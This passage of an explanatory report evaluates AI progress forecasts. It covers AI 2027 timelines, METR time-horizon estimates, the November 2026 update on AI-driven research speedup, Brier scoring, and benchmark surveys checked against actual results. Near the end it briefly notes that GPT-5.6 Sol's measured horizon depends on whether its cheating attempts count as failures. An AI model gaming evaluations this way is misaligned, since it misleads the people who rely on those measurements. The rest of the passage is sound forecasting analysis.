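| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of one another, while the late ones are 40 years apart. Part of the difference comes from adjustments outside the model. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's answer, but also considered how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's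 pace, and the figure was about 75% by the summer.

From August onwards, the forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a later date would not count against the forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

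The update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Such a system can presumably take over the coding too, so Lifland's August median of January 2030 for an automated coder no longer fits his view.

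The forecasters used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

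The first method keeps the August model but uses only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution in November 2026. Of 10,000 histories with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 would have reached a speedup of 1.7 by then, so the forecast comes from a small fraction of the simulations. This is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound, but the forecasters suspect that some of its assumptions are wrong and have not worked out which. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

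The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of 1.3, the lower end of METR's range, and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.2. If the pace had doubled but AI had caused less than half of the increase, as Tadepalli argues, the contribution would be below 1.33. The other methods provide only a partial check, since staff reports and automation levels also come mainly from Anthropic.

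The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that people who sharply changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

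### Software tasks that are cheap to verify

A single milestone date can hide large differences between kinds of coding. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt divides software tasks by how easily someone can check the result:

- For some tasks, the agent can cheaply check its own work, for example when it has to write a faster replacement for an existing program and can compare the two.
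- For others, a company can check the result during training or testing, but the agent can't easily check it while it works.
- The rest are hard for anyone to check, such as designing software that other engineers will find easy to extend.

He thinks performance drops most between the first group and the second. Companies can train models on both, but only the first allows hill climbing. He also separates tasks that need new ideas from tasks that mostly need persistence.

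Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. He forecast that this horizon would reach years to decades by the end of 2026. For 90% success, he expected a horizon of only hours or days. These estimates are rough and based largely on demonstrations, since nobody has timed people on a large set of year-long projects.

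In two of his own trials, he gave agents software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor and he had spent an hour or two writing guidance. On a hard AI research problem that was easy to verify, they made at most a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at deciding which ideas to pursue.

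Greenblatt had expected horizons on the easiest group to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but now thought the ratio was about 20. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. With Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours as the reference point, the same model would have three very different horizons:

| Kind of software work | 50% horizon |
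|---|---|
| Cheap to verify, few new ideas | about 240 hours |
| METR's suite | 12 hours |
| Random tasks inside an AI company | 4 to 6 hours |

The horizons in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. If both doubled every four months, agents would reach a given task length on the easiest work about two years before they reached it on a company's ordinary tasks. The lag could be longer if, as Greenblatt believes, growth on the easiest tasks is already faster than exponential. An agent that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep going on a task of almost any length. This supports Lifland's side of the argument with titotal for one kind of software work, but gives little reason to expect the same curve for work in which mistakes are hard to notice.

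An agent could finish a year-long project of the easiest kind and still not be an automated coder. A company that fired its engineers would also lose the people who design its systems and decide what to build, and agents may still be weak at both. Greenblatt thinks that little of the research at AI companies is easy to verify at every step. Given a precise specification, agents can speed up an experiment, and they can build a simple internal tool, but checking a change to a full-scale training run requires expensive experiments.

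He was therefore more cautious about AI research as a whole than about the easiest software tasks. He gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research and development than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave a 26% chance of full automation by then, where firing them would slow progress by only about 5%.

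## Testing forecasts against what happened

Greenblatt's forecasts for the end of 2028 are hard to test because the date is two years away, and even then a test would require a company to fire its researchers, which no company will do for that purpose. Forecasts about benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026 are easier to check because most of the dates have passed and the scores are published.

### How to score a forecast

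A test needs a question whose answer both sides will accept. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. After METR's report on Anthropic, one reader could already call this prediction false, and another could reply that people still direct the research. A better question is whether METR will report a 50% time horizon above 24 hours by a set date, because the answer depends on a published number.

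Some forecasts can't be checked against a number, but a vote can settle them. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The vote will measure the panel's opinion, which is easily confused with whether artificial general intelligence actually exists. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, the blogger titotal analysed an error in the framing of an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

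The forecaster also has to state a probability or a range. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

This is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating makes her expected score worse. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound confident, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score she would get by answering 50% to every question.

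That last strategy is a baseline, and a forecast is useful only if it beats one. The simplest baseline for a benchmark is that the score will stay the same, and a harder one to beat is that the recent trend will continue.

### Six methods and one forecast

A backtest withholds the later data from the method, but the analyst has usually seen it. She can choose the benchmarks and the type of curve knowing roughly how things turned out, and she can drop a method that does badly. Someone who publishes a forecast in advance can't do either.

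Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* and then used one to predict scores for January 2026, about ten months ahead.

Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly, either from a model's release date or from the computing power used to train it. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the benchmark score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other is PC-1, the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

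Forecasting a benchmark score from a release date via Elo takes two steps. A straight line fitted to the record-setting models predicts the best model's Elo rating on a given date. An S-shaped curve fitted to the results of all models then converts that rating into a score.

For the backtest, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks and calculated the typical error (the root mean square) for record-setting models:

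| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Release date, then PC-1 | 8.2 |
| Release date, then Elo | 9.5 |
| Computing power, then PC-1 | 10.5 |
| Computing power directly | 11.9 |
| Release date directly | 12.5 |
| Computing power, then Elo | 19.7 |

They chose the second-best route because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, whereas many lack some of the scores needed to calculate PC-1. They used release dates because companies no longer publish how much computing power they use.

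The backtest supports the real forecast less strongly than the table suggests. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers acknowledge having little evidence about longer ones. None of the six benchmarks in the backtest tested agents, while all three in the forecast did. The differences between the methods are also based on a handful of record-setting models.

The researchers made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best harness available. The distinction matters a great deal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. The last column gives the top scores at the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

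| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best harness were six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The typical error across the two was about 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 in the backtest. (The paper's list of contributions gives the SWE-bench Verified forecast as 85% instead of 87%, which would make that error smaller.) The 54% forecast remains untested because it is for a simple harness, and the public results come from heavily optimised ones.

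The error on RE-Bench is larger, and part of it probably comes from the harness too. The forecast used scores from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best performance out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that score about a year early. This was inside the interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so it is weak evidence that the forecast was good.

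They had warned that their method might be too cautious because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. Their forecasts did turn out too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but too high for SWE-bench Verified.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

People made predictions about the same three benchmarks in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The 421 participants were mostly readers of the site, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the baseline of no change:

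| Benchmark | Score around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error of the forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

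The forecasters easily beat the baseline on four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they did only slightly better than a forecast of no progress, but this result depends on the starting score. The survey first listed 55%, and OpenAI announced its model o3 with 71.7% soon afterwards. Measured from 55%, the "no change" error is 26 points and the forecast looks good.

Pimpale and colleagues' formula and the survey median gave nearly the same forecast for SWE-bench Verified, and both were too high. *AI 2027* also overshot, forecasting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Faulty problems in the benchmark are one possible reason. Epoch AI doubted this, citing analyses that put the share of faulty problems at 5–10%, but OpenAI's later audit implies about 16%. If that is right, a curve that levels off at 100% will overshoot.

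OpenAI used its safety framework to rate the risk from its models in several areas, and survey participants also estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The 30% forecast pushed the average above 0.25, even though the other two scored better than that. Three events are far too few to conclude that the forecasters were bad.

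The largest error was in the forecast of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion.

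Some participants added 80% intervals, which should contain the result 80% of the time. Across the seven questions with numerical answers, about 77% did, ranging from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. The overall figure is only weak evidence of good calibration because the 906 intervals were tested against just seven results. If revenue had grown as most people expected, the same intervals would have looked too wide.

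### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, although she had overestimated almost every benchmark and expected only $17 billion in revenue. On 14 January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she registered forecasts for the end of the year:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 h 49 min | 15 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |
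| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | not given | 169 | not given |
| Revenue of the same three companies | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |

Cotra started from the long-run trend for the horizon, which gave slightly less than 20 hours, and added a few hours in case progress had sped up. Extending the faster trend since 2023, with a doubling every 131 days, would have given about 40 hours, her 80th percentile. Most of her uncertainty was therefore about which past period's trend to extend.

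Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The suite had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

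Cotra also gave a reason to expect faster growth. A year-long software project usually consists of many shorter pieces that a team can work on in parallel. If agents can divide up a project and keep good records, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

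Her January forecast may turn out less wrong than she thought, at least on METR's original tasks. Claude Mythos reached about 16 hours in the spring, just above her 20th percentile. If that doubled every four months, it would be a little over 70 hours by the end of December, above her first forecast but below her second. But METR had almost no tasks hard enough to measure such an increase. As she had expected, the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November differ from those she based her forecast on.

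Her index forecast has done better. She added one year of growth to the current score, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a similar question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos to its chart with 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median and nearly met the other two, with more than seven months to go. (Naam gives about four hours for the same model, which would exceed all three.)

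The panel's medians match the older, slower trend, although METR had first published evidence of a faster one over a year earlier. If a horizon of 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 6.4 hours. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Two more doublings from Mythos's horizon would be enough to reach eight hours.

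### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario makes many predictions, and some may come true early and others late. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025 by pace. If the scenario predicts that a measure will reach some value in six months and it takes nine, the pace is 67%. They put the overall pace of the quantitative predictions at about 65%, and by the summer of 2026 they thought it was more like 75%.

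In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be later than this simple scaling implies, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

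The 65% depends on how they weighted the predictions. They averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across categories. Counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept up with the forecast. They had a sensible reason not to do this, since computing power is a weak indicator of how capable the resulting models are. But the choice changes the result by as much as the later revision did.

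The grade for time horizons is even less stable, because the published graph, which was the most widely shared picture of the forecast, contained an error. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, which would make the forecast much too fast. Compared with a central trajectory from the model that was supposed to produce the graph, it had grown at 104% of the predicted pace, which would make the forecast almost exactly right.

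In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's series of posts noted that the graph's faster-than-exponential line reached a horizon of four hours at the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would come close to four hours by then. The commenter was right, as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

Even the 104% is weak support for the model, because after nine months a faster-than-exponential curve still looks much like an ordinary exponential. The central trajectory implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To reach that from Mythos's 3 hours, the horizon would have to double about every 50 days, compared with 89 days in METR's fastest estimate.

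The forecasters judged that their qualitative predictions did well. They had expected agents that could book a trip or order a meal but attracted few users, and coding agents that worked increasingly on their own. But they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of the others, and later estimated its lead at zero to two months. Some of the successes were easy to predict. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that one prediction, that companies would write documents specifying how their models should behave, was already true when they published it.

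Naam accepts that forecasters have often been remarkably accurate, but still considers the scenario a dramatic overestimate of what AI can do in real research. These views are compatible because most of the accurate forecasts were about benchmarks. The AI Digest's survey, for example, had no question about how often agents succeed at their users' actual work.

### Errors in both directions

Many forecasters underestimated how much AI research would speed up in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

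METR's central estimate suggests that Greenblatt's forecast was too low. But at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, well within what he expected. This uncertainty is too large to score his forecast the way one would score an election forecast.

Mowshowitz also considers a doubled pace to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, which has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. But the doubling includes other causes, and AI's share of it corresponds to a factor of about 1.7. By that comparison, the scenario was close to reality, and possibly slightly ahead of it.

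In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without a large jump.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive also moved both ways. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. It follows individuals because a group's median can change when different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. This is a problem for forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can join a question at any time. Even when a forecaster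 does change their mind, that doesn't show whether the earlier forecast was wrong, since nobody yet knows the right date.

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 erred in both directions, which makes them harder to correct than if they had always been too high or too low. Forecasters were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and revenue, and Cotra's errors on time horizons and benchmark scores had opposite signs in successive years.

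### When the yardstick changes

The measure used in a forecast may change before the forecast date. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the survey year, and about 10% of its tasks rely on live data from the web. The survey's organisers first settled the OSWorld question at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April, so nobody could score the forecasts about it.

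Smaller changes are easy to miss. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody had tested some of the other leading models. The FrontierMath forecasts started from OpenAI's figure of about 24% for o3, but they were resolved using Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, because Epoch AI switched to a new statistical method before the end of 2026. A well-written forecasting question includes the version of the test and how the question will be resolved if that test becomes unavailable.

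Even if the test stays the same, noise can make it impossible to tell whether a forecast was right. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes all three of Cotra's percentiles for the end of the year. GPT-5.6 Sol is even harder to compare with her forecast, because its time horizon falls below her 20th percentile if cheating counts as failure and above her 80th if METR excludes those attempts. Adding more long tasks can reduce the uncertainty. With the larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

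### Few outcomes, and the ones people remember

Five benchmarks provide less evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than five independent tests would, because the same models set the records on several of them. When OpenAI announced o3, the top score rose from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath. A forecaster who had expected one strong model that winter would have looked accurate on both.

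The predictions people remember are also a biased sample. People share them because they are bold, so they reveal little about the typical forecaster. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it judges mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. A single failure at 60% isn't strong evidence against the forecaster, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster fails on 40% of such predictions.

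A survey that scores everyone on the same questions avoids this selection, but one year of results is weak evidence. Epoch AI compared participants who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but if the groups were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 therefore could not show which group was right about that date, the most important one in the survey.
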